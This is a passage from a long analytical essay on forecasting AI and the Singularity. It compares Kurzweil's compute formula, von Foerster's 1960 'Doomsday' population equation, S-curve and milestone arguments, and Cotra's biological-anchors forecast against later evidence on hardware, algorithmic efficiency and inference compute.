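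The last law is dW/dt = W^a, with a greater than 1. If a = 2 and W starts at 1, the solution is W = 1/(1 − t), so W reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, so W doubles infinitely many times before t = 1, when it becomes infinite. This is called a finite-time singularity. For other values of a greater than 1, with the same starting point, W becomes infinite at t = 1/(a − 1), which is t = 100 if a is 1.01. If a is exactly 1, W grows exponentially and remains finite at all times.

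Kurzweil rejects this law as a description of technology. He finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thinks the data match a double exponential. His own curve therefore has no singular point, and its yearly percentage growth is only slightly higher in 2045 than in 2044. To date the Singularity, he has to choose a level on the curve, which he bases on his estimates of the brain's computing power and the human population.

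### Kurzweil's formula and its dates

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to data on calculating machines and computers of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

For 1900, the exponent is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5, so $1,000 bought 10^-5 cps, or a little less than one calculation a day. For 2000, the exponent is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion cps. The doubling time in the formula falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000.

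Solving for the year shows when $1,000 will buy any target of 10^x cps:

year = 1900 + 100 × ln((x + 11)/6) / ln(3.4).

For one human brain, x = 16 and the year is 2022.9. For the whole human race, x = 26 and the year is 2048.7. Kurzweil rounds these to 2023 and 2049, and adds that one cent will buy a brain's worth of computing in about 2037. The formula does not match the timetable in the main text of his book. It gives about 2026 for 10^17 cps, where the timetable gives the early 2030s, and 2049 for 10^26 cps, where the timetable gives the mid-2040s.

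The formula also fits poorly with the model behind it. In the model, the growth rate of computing power rises only because society spends more on computing, so the fitted curve implies that spending grew about 1.2 percent a year, or 3.4-fold over the century. Kurzweil put spending at about a trillion dollars a year when he wrote, which would imply nearly $300 billion a year around 1900, decades before anyone built an electronic computer. The curve may still describe the data well, but the derivation does not explain it and so gives little reason to expect the curve to continue.

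The dates change surprisingly little when the target changes:

| Target for $1,000 | Year by the formula |
|---|---|
| 10^13 cps | 2013 |
| 10^16 cps | 2023 |
| 10^19 cps | 2032 |
| 10^23 cps | 2042 |
| 10^26 cps | 2049 |
| 10^29 cps | 2055 |

If Kurzweil's figure for the human race is a thousand times too low, the date moves from 2049 to 2055, and if it is a thousand times too high, the date moves to 2042. The shifts are small because a factor of a thousand is only about ten doublings, and by the late 2040s the formula has computing power doubling every eight months. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power can therefore be far off without changing the date much. Even the lowest and highest estimates of the speed needed to run a mind, 10^12 and 10^19 operations per second, give dates only 22 years apart on this curve.

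The date depends much more on the growth curve than on the target. Suppose that from 2000 onwards computing power had kept doubling every 1.2 years, the formula's rate for that year, instead of speeding up further. Then $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps in about 2067. If it had doubled every two years, the date would be about 2110, around sixty years later than on Kurzweil's curve. A thousandfold error in the target moves the date on his curve by far less. Slower growth also makes the target matter more, because at two years per doubling a thousandfold change in the target moves the date by twenty years.

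### The prediction for 2023

Kurzweil's first date has passed, so we can compare his prediction with computers that people could buy. Graphics processors offered some of the cheapest arithmetic on sale. By Nvidia's specifications, its GeForce RTX 4090, launched in October 2022 at $1,599, could perform about 83 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. That is about 5 × 10^13 operations per second for each $1,000, or roughly 1/190 of 10^16.

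The result depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Nvidia's headline figure for AI work on the same card is about 1.3 × 10^15 operations per second, using 8-bit numbers and counting operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. On that basis, $1,000 bought about 8 × 10^14 operations per second, a twelfth of the prediction. Since a cps is only roughly comparable to a FLOP/s, either comparison is arguable. Both overstate what $1,000 bought, because they use peak speeds and leave out the cost of the rest of the computer.

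Kurzweil's formula reaches the 32-bit figure in about 2016 and the 8-bit figure in about 2020, so the card was between three and seven years behind his curve. That is a modest error for a forecast made in 2005. The slow rate of improvement casts more doubt on the later dates. Nvidia launched the previous card in the series, the RTX 3090, in September 2020 at $1,499, with a 32-bit speed of about 36 trillion operations per second. Over the next two years, the computing speed that $1,000 bought rose about 2.2-fold, while the formula requires almost a fivefold increase. Two products are thin evidence for a trend, but if that pace is typical, the gap will keep widening.

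### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

An earlier forecast shows that a curve can fit the past very well and still predict something impossible. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois calculated the date on which the world's population would become infinite. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) uses 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and excludes any that seemed to be copied from another.

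Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. A population of fruit flies in a milk bottle grows quickly at first, then levels off as the flies compete for food, so its graph is S-shaped. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could form better coalitions against nature, so growth per person might rise as the population grew. They wrote this as dN/dt = a0N^(1 + 1/k), where N is the population and a0 and k are constants to estimate from the data.

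The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. Roughly, the population is 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The fitted value of k was 0.990, so the exponent in the growth law is about 2.01. This is the same law that Kurzweil later rejected for technology, with a very close to 2. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining. (The paper prints 0.445 of it, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

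The typical error across the 24 points was about 7 percent. The decimal .87 of a year falls on 13 November, a Friday in 2026. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* describes the resulting title as a masterpiece of public relations. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was not a serious prediction.

The three researchers had a good argument for trusting the extrapolation. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population evidence available in his time, would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. The researchers had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last data point. But if the equation is extended into the past, it gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, which is many times the age of the universe. They acknowledged this and attributed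 it to people not always having been able to communicate.

The forecast did well for about three decades. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than the forecasts of most demographers, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby described world population as "Still Ahead of Schedule" in the title of a 1987 *Science* paper, which appears in his *Papers on World Population*. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms reports finding population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. Population began to fall behind at about that time, around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

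The equation can be set beside the years in which the population passed each round number, as Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives them:

| Year | Actual population | Population by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | about 42 billion |
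| October 2026 | about 8.3 billion | about 2,000 billion |

Between 1974 and 1987 the real population grew by about 1.7 percent a year, while the equation required about 2.2 percent. The totals in 1987 still seemed to fit the equation, because the real population had started above the equation's figure, which did not catch up until the 1990s. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that the growth rate had reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out, and that nobody knew it at the time.

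dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports a United Nations estimate of about 8.3 billion people when the date passed. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) gives the US Census Bureau's figure for July 2026 as 8.2 billion. The equation gave a population of 8.3 billion for 2004. UA.News describes the failed model as exponential growth, a common mistake. An exponential curve would also have overshot the real population, but it would not have produced a doomsday, because exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date.

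### Why population left the curve

The equation makes the growth rate depend only on the number of people. Demographers consider births and deaths separately, which shows why the acceleration ended. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that the earlier boom came mainly from keeping children alive, through better nutrition, sanitation and an understanding of germs. Families were not having many more children. Falling child mortality can speed up growth only until most children survive, so Spears considers the boom a one-time event that von Foerster mistook for a feedback loop.

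Parents then chose to have fewer children. Women had about four children each on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, a researcher at Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research told dpa-AFX. Contraception made the choice easier, and education and paid work gave women more say in it. Some of the reasons were economic. The world's families were moving from farms, where children can help with the work, to cities, where they cost money for many years.

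Governments also tried to reduce births directly. India ran forced sterilisation campaigns from 1975 to 1977, and China introduced its one-child policy in 1979. Spears believes birth rates would probably have fallen without them. Growth had peaked more than a decade before either policy, which supports him at least on how the slowdown began. But this doesn't show how much the policies added later. Measuring that would require comparing countries with and without them.

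To slow population growth, von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half and reduce the average family to just over two children. Their suggestions included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. The world has since come close to their targets, and the birth rate is slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. Most of the change came from parents' own decisions, without central coordination.

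The world's population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children and people are living longer. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The World’s Population Hasn’t Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century* finds that population growth in many places has been close to a straight line since 1961, which means that the percentage growth rate has fallen steadily. A straight line fits Indonesia's population with an R² of 0.9995, where R² measures how much of the variation the line accounts for and 1 is a perfect fit.

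### Projections and forecasts

Whether the 1960 paper was wrong depends partly on whether it made a projection or a forecast. A projection works out what follows if certain assumptions hold, and a forecast asserts what will actually happen. Demographers in official agencies generally call their work projections, so whoever uses the numbers bears the risk of relying on them. The subtitle of *Doomsday* is a projection because it makes an infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* also presented it as conditional, adding that people would have to avoid nuclear war and develop an unlimited supply of food. When critics objected, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied in *Science* in 1962 under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

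The paper is correct as a projection, because its conclusion follows from its premise. But the three researchers also made unconditional forecasts. They wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would feed everyone for at least three more generations. Their evidence was that the premise had held for two thousand years.

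According to Spears, demographers knew at the time that population growth did not work as the equation assumed, and some wrote to *Science* to call the result "ridiculous". Their predictions were nevertheless less accurate than the equation's for about twenty years. A forecaster who compared the two records in 1985 would have chosen the wrong side, so a short run of success is weak evidence that a curve will continue.

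Kurzweil's formula gives a sound projection that $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps in 2049 if price-performance follows his double exponential until then. To turn this into a forecast, he needs to explain why the growth will continue, including why companies and governments will keep paying for it.

### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks no such growth can continue. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that everything which seems to grow exponentially is really on the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic,

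X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0))),

where M is the ceiling, t0 is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains. Long before the midpoint there is so much room that the second factor hardly changes, and the curve is almost exactly exponential.

Modis calculates that an exponential matching the early part of the S-curve is 15 percent too high once the process has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, and 100 percent too high at the midpoint. A trend that has just begun to bend visibly away from its exponential therefore has about a sevenfold increase left. He also estimates that US oil production, transistor counts and world population each began to have a serious effect on society at between 7 and 13 percent of their ceilings. Kurzweil claims that many trends are now approaching such a point, which he calls the knee of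 the curve. If so, Modis argues, they have at most about a fourteenfold increase left, far too little for a Singularity.

This argument is weak because it relies on a knee. As Modis points out, an exponential has no knee, and where one appears to be depends on the scale of the graph. Without a knee, his calculation does not show how far away the ceiling is. An S-curve whose ceiling is a thousand times today's level differs from an exponential by only 0.1 percent today, and no data on computer prices are accurate enough to detect that. His forecast for transistors has also done badly. He expected the number on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold from 2012, when the largest had a few billion. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor for data centres released in 2022, has 80 billion.

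Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but replies that when one levels off another takes over, so a series of S-curves makes up a longer exponential. This is arithmetically possible, since five technologies that each improve performance a thousandfold before stalling would together improve it by a factor of 10^15. Modis answers that the series lies inside a larger S-curve, which must level off too. Kurzweil agrees, but thinks this will happen only after the Singularity.

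Modis and Kurzweil still disagree about how high the last ceiling is. Price-performance has to rise by a factor of about 4 × 10^16 to get from the formula's value for 2000 to 10^26, and both sides need evidence about future technologies to say whether it can. The history of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, gives some support to Modis. Gordon Moore put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975, while in Kurzweil's account the growth of price-performance sped up over the same period. The two measures are different, since computers can become cheaper or better designed without having more transistors, but if one major source of progress slows down, others have to make up for it.

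The same facts can easily support opposite curves, as world population shows. Modis finds that it followed an S-curve "in an exemplary way" from 1900 to 2009. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted a curve that goes to infinity to population data that included more than half of those years. Modis cites overpopulation as an example of a runaway trend that society brought under control, partly unintentionally.

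### Milestones of evolution

Kurzweil also supports his account with a much longer history. He plots major events, from the formation of the galaxy to the discovery of the structure of DNA, against the time until the next such event, and the intervals shrink steadily. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analyses one of these lists. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, turns each interval upside down to get a rate. If the next event came a thousand years later, the rate is one thousandth of an event per year. He finds that

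y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

fits the rates with an R² of 0.999, where y is the rate and t the year. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but this curve is a hyperbola, with a finite-time singularity in 2029. Kurzweil had therefore published evidence for the law he rejects in his appendix. The list also came from Modis, who compiled it and does not believe in the Singularity at all.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up a similar list in 2003 from other sources, without knowing of Modis's. Korotayev's method gives 2027 for Panov's list, almost the same date as the population equation gives. Korotayev takes this as evidence of a real regularity in evolution. He thinks the late 2020s are more likely to be an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows, than the start of an explosion.

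A sceptic can object that someone had to choose the milestones. In Korotayev's formula, the wait for the next event is always about 0.49 of the time left until 2029. A historian who picks events with this spacing will produce the same pattern whatever really happened. Most people remember recent events in more detail, so they might count the printing press and the computer separately but treat a hundred million years of early animal life as one step. Every list also has to stop at the present, so the intervals will shrink towards a date close to the time of writing, and a historian with the same habits in 1800 could have found a singularity in the nineteenth century.

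The high R² is only weak evidence that the events weren't chosen to fit the pattern. The rates in the list range from about one event in billions of years to one in decades, and over such a range nearly any steady acceleration gives an R² close to 1. The agreement between Modis and Panov is better evidence because it rules out one person having arranged the events to fit, though the two could still have shared a habit in choosing them. To test for that, researchers would need a rule for what counts as a milestone, written down before anyone looked at the dates.

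Population estimates are less open to this objection, because people can be counted without deciding which of them are important. The calculation about Charlemagne also suggests that the date near 2026 did not depend on when the data ended. So population had the strongest evidence of the three series that point to the late 2020s, but it had stopped following its curve by the mid-1990s.

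## Whether reaching the number brings the ability

Computers have already passed most of the estimates of the brain's computing power, so we can check whether human-level intelligence arrived at the same time. For each estimate, the table gives the first supercomputer to exceed it on the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers by measured speed.

| Operations per second | Estimate for one brain | First machine past it | AI at about that time |
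|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | Moravec, 1974 | ASCI Red, 1997 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess |
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | Earth Simulator, 2002 | iRobot sold its first robot vacuum cleaners |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | A driverless car finished a 132-mile desert course |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | Roadrunner, 2008 | Google offered voice search on the iPhone |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | K computer, 2011 | IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
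| 10^17 | Carlsmith, top of his main range | Summit, 2018 | OpenAI released its first GPT language model |

None of these machines came close to human-level intelligence. The K computer could perform about 3 × 10^23 operations in a year, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. With perfect efficiency, the K computer could have done the same training by the end of 2012, but nobody knew how. Google researchers didn't publish the Transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses, until 2017.

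AI companies now have much faster machines. Meta trained its Llama 4 models on 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 39 percent of their peak speed, according to a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post about how quickly AI software improves. Each chip peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the training ran at about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 1,200 times Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 for one brain. In 2024 the company xAI opened a cluster with 100,000 of the same chips, which peaks at 10,000 times Kurzweil's figure. In 2025 its owner, Elon Musk, announced a successor with about 550,000 newer chips, each roughly two and a half times as fast. Together they would peak at about 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second, or 140,000 times Kurzweil's figure. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that matching one brain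 would take more than 10^21 operations per second.

AI has improved enormously since the K computer, but it has not matched people at everything. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. By his account, these systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds, had moved on to tasks that take hours, and were close to handling tasks that take a full day.

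Kurzweil considered hardware necessary but not sufficient. He expected supercomputers to match the brain in 2010 and adequate software to follow about fifteen years later. The K computer reached his estimate of the brain's computing power about a year late, and capable chatbots appeared in the early 2020s, so his timetable has held up fairly well. But he was wrong about how the software would arrive. He expected it to come from copying the brain's methods from scans, and companies instead got it by training networks on enormous amounts of text.

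Turing's threshold of 10^9 bits has a similar history. Home computers had about that much memory by 2000, the year he had in mind, but no program could play his game well. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each, or about 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller program might do as well, so his figure may still be enough, but it did not show when the ability would come.

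### What Moravec predicted

Critics of brain-based forecasts often begin by claiming that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, which would have been badly wrong. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by a group that forecasts AI progress, repeats the claim and adds that in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected that if the trend continued, $10 million supercomputers would reach his estimate of 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would reach it by 2030. The section's heading puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. Elsewhere he describes robots that will work alongside people in half a century, or about 2038.

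Moravec thought AI researchers depended on the computers they could use every day, which were closer to personal computers than to the world's fastest machines. The later dates fit this view better than 2010 does. A reader gets a prediction of human-level AI in 2010 only by assuming that it would arrive with the first supercomputer fast enough to run it, which Moravec did not write.

Both of Moravec's hardware predictions came true early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktop machines for about $5 million, and it ran at just over 10^13 operations per second. By 2017 a $699 graphics card was as fast. Critics are therefore wrong to attribute the failed prediction to Moravec, though they are right to criticise the inference from computing power to ability. Anyone who expected human-level AI as soon as a supercomputer reached 10^13 has been wrong since 2002.

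### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people can. The essay is an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy, and it is one of the places where Moravec gets the date of 2010. (It also puts the arrival of 10^13 operations per second in 2008, when supercomputers in fact reached 10^15.)

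Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the other two. He compares computation with electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because we know how differently brains and chips use power. He argues that they probably use computation just as differently, and that not knowing the details is no reason to expect the amounts to match.

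He also gives reasons to think that a computer could need less computing power. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can take only about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing many things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another, and it can imitate parallel work by taking the parts in turn. Parallel hardware generally can't imitate sequential work in the same way, because a step that needs the result of the previous one has to wait for it. Some jobs that require a great deal of parallel work from the brain may therefore require little computation from a chip.

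Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. If methods had improved at Cotra's rate, a programmer limited to the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He considered this plainly false, because the older techniques would not have worked at that scale at all.

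### Replies to Yudkowsky

*Biological Anchors* quotes Karnofsky's reply to the comparison with electricity. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily with useful power consumption, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if nobody had a better measure. He thinks all of this is roughly true of computation. The two resources differ because AI developers have found that more computation makes the same method work better, but have not found that more electricity does, except by powering more computation.

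Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that computation deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. The computing power used for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it has grown by only a few. Knowing how fast computing power grows helps narrow the dates even if nobody knows the exact threshold. For example, suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the twelve orders of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP. If the largest training runs grow by five orders of magnitude within that range in one decade, the chance of reaching the requirement in that decade is 5 in 12, or about 42 percent. If they grow by only one, the chance is about 8 percent. Shulman concluded that AGI is most likely to arrive while investment is growing quickly, and less likely in any given year once growth slows.

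Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, doubted that hardware could have mattered so much. She asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo with any sensible amount of extra computing power, or whether simple 1960s chatbots could match GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each method works well over a range of computing power and then gains little from more. New methods extend the range, and researchers tend to find them soon after computers that can run them become available.

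Experiments with chess show why the two sides could look at the same history and disagree. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her report, compared the winner of the 1995 world computer championship with a modern program. A team with modern software could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while a team with modern hardware could have won at less than a thousandth of the cost. On that comparison, hardware mattered more. But software matters far more for matching the programs of 2015, because the old program could not play that well on any realistic computer.

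These replies defend a range of dates, and Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against a single date. Shulman's argument also depends on someone finding a method that keeps improving as computing power grows. Developers have had such a method, the Transformer, since 2020, so Shulman's argument has worked better than Yudkowsky expected.

### How the biological anchors forecast turned out

Cotra's report allows a better test than Moravec's book because it gives probabilities and a growth rate for each input. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

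To reach these dates, she forecast the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used multiplied by the gains from better methods. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI that helps with AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. John Crox compared the assumptions in 2025 with measurements by Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the results as yearly multiples:

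| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.) Over five years, growth of 3.6× a year multiplies effective compute by about 600, and growth of 10.7× multiplies it by about 140,000. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation. Part of the remaining gap in the first row arose because developers trained each model for longer. About three quarters of the total error, on a logarithmic scale, came from the efficiency of methods. She had expected it to improve by about 30 percent a year, and the later figure is 200 percent.

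The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate of effective compute. The largest training run in 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's anchors was near 10^33, ten orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows 3.6× a year, it reaches that level in about 18 years, in 2038. At 10.7× a year, it takes under ten years and gets there in 2030. Correcting only the efficiency of methods gives 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2038 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and put some weight on much higher anchors.

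Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown compared programs that recognise images. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than the best of 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two or three years for transformative AI, because researchers cannot aim directly at that as they can at a standard test. Her model also used a single value for each rate. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, pointed out that this made its forecast too certain, because nobody knew the rates that well.

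### The dispute in 2026

Alexander concluded that Cotra's method was sound and that one badly wrong parameter spoiled the result. He thinks she was right that AI would improve smoothly as effective compute grew and that companies would build giant data centres. He also thinks her strange anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network that works on tasks of hours to days barely changes the predicted date.

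Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that the anchors had never carried any information. Multiplying several guesses gives a useful rough estimate only if the quantities are connected with the answer and each guess is within a factor of two or so. The errors then partly cancel, and five such guesses would typically be off by a factor of about five in total. The evolution anchor consists mostly of the nervous systems of tiny worms, which suggested to the critics that the whole procedure was disconnected from how anyone would build AI. Even if two absurd estimates cancel out, that does not make the estimates between them more reliable.

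They also disputed that progress had come from increases in training computation, as Cotra expected. Up to GPT-4, each main generation of OpenAI's models used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before. By outside estimates, GPT-5 used only two or three times as much as GPT-4. Much of its improvement came from letting the model work for longer on each question, which Cotra's model did not include. Alexander noticed the same change but thought it too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted.

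The evidence for Alexander's side is weaker than it looks. He reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also changed the threshold. Crox judged that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and he used this to work out how much more effective compute full automation would need. That lowered the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. The online version of Davidson's model originally gave about 2040. Correcting only the growth rates moved the date to late 2034, and correcting only the threshold moved it to 2032. It took both changes to get a date near 2030, and the new threshold was based on observing AI at work rather than on biology.

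The 2030 date is also still a forecast. Alexander supports it by noting that it matches what informed people now expect, but those people have seen the same data. Measurements have contradicted Cotra's growth rates, but nobody can test her anchors the same way until someone builds transformative AI and reports how much computation it took.

### A threshold that keeps falling

Because methods improve, the computation needed for a fixed task falls every year, so a threshold that accurately marked an ability in one year would soon be far too high. If a task needs C FLOP today and methods become g times as efficient each year, it will need C/g^t FLOP after t years. At g = 3, a task that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 4 × 10^23 in five years and about 1.7 × 10^21 in ten.

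Researchers disagree about g:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What a 10^26 FLOP task needs after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.3× | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× | 7 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language models | 2.1× | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8× | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI's later figure | 3.0× | 4 × 10^23 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 guess | 4× | 10^23 |

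The results in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 270, partly because people choose to measure different things. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) counts savings only on something a program could already do in 2012. It warns that its figure of 44 times might strongly underestimate progress, because the calculation leaves out the work of making new abilities possible. If an old method would have needed an astronomical amount of computation to reach a new ability, the gain from the new method is also astronomical.

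The size of the model matters as well. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models and found that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They assumed in their main calculation that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, because allowing for other patterns hardly changed the fit.

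Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models and removing improvements from them. Everything they tested, combined with published estimates for other innovations, accounted for an efficiency gain of less than 100 times in small models. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. By extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to the Transformer made training about 350 times more efficient at that scale.

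A better balance between model size and data (3.7 times) and several smaller improvements (2.6 times) brought their total to about 3,360. That is within a factor of seven of 22,000, but most of it depends on a long extrapolation. Their largest networks had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the result at 2023 scale. Even so, Ho has mostly accepted their main point, according to a discussion under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

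If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what looks like yearly progress in methods comes from growth in computing power. Suppose developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and invented nothing else. As their training runs grew, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown too, and a researcher comparing the two would have recorded rapid progress every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of modern models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but does not improve compared with ordinary Transformers.

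*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this in a formula. The usual assumption is that capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the computation used in training. The alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 10 and A is 100, then C is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100, because there is too little computation to use the better methods. A developer with a small computer would therefore benefit much less from five years of progress than the table suggests.

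Some estimates also count things that others leave out. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2, and by early 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could match its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that roughly a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from code that uses the chips better, and 8 from better training text. Progress was about 1.3× a year if only the learning methods count, and about 1.9× if the code and text count too. The post argues that Amodei's 4× probably includes some gains that other people count as hardware, so multiplying it by the growth of computing power would count them twice. Commenters disagreed, and one listed more than a dozen recent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested.

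Alexander's simpler explanation for Cotra's low figure is that researchers had already found the easy improvements in image recognition, while many remained to be found in the most advanced AI. That may also be true, and nobody has yet separated its effect from that of scale.

### Computation spent on each answer

The total computation used to train a model doesn't include the computation it uses to answer questions. In 2024 OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models by rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

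Running a language model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model with 10^11 parameters therefore uses about 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of working, it uses about 10^16, a hundred times as much and equal to Kurzweil's estimate of what a brain does in one second. The computation used in training is the same in both cases, but on a hard mathematical problem the answer written after the working is much more likely to be right.

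Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models had about the same effect as using ten times as much training computation, though each answer costs more. This limits the method, because at some point hiring a person becomes cheaper. Whether a model has an ability can therefore depend on how much is spent on each answer, so a threshold for ability would have to specify the computation for both training and answering. Laws that regulate AI by its total training computation have the same problem.

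### Whether abilities appear suddenly

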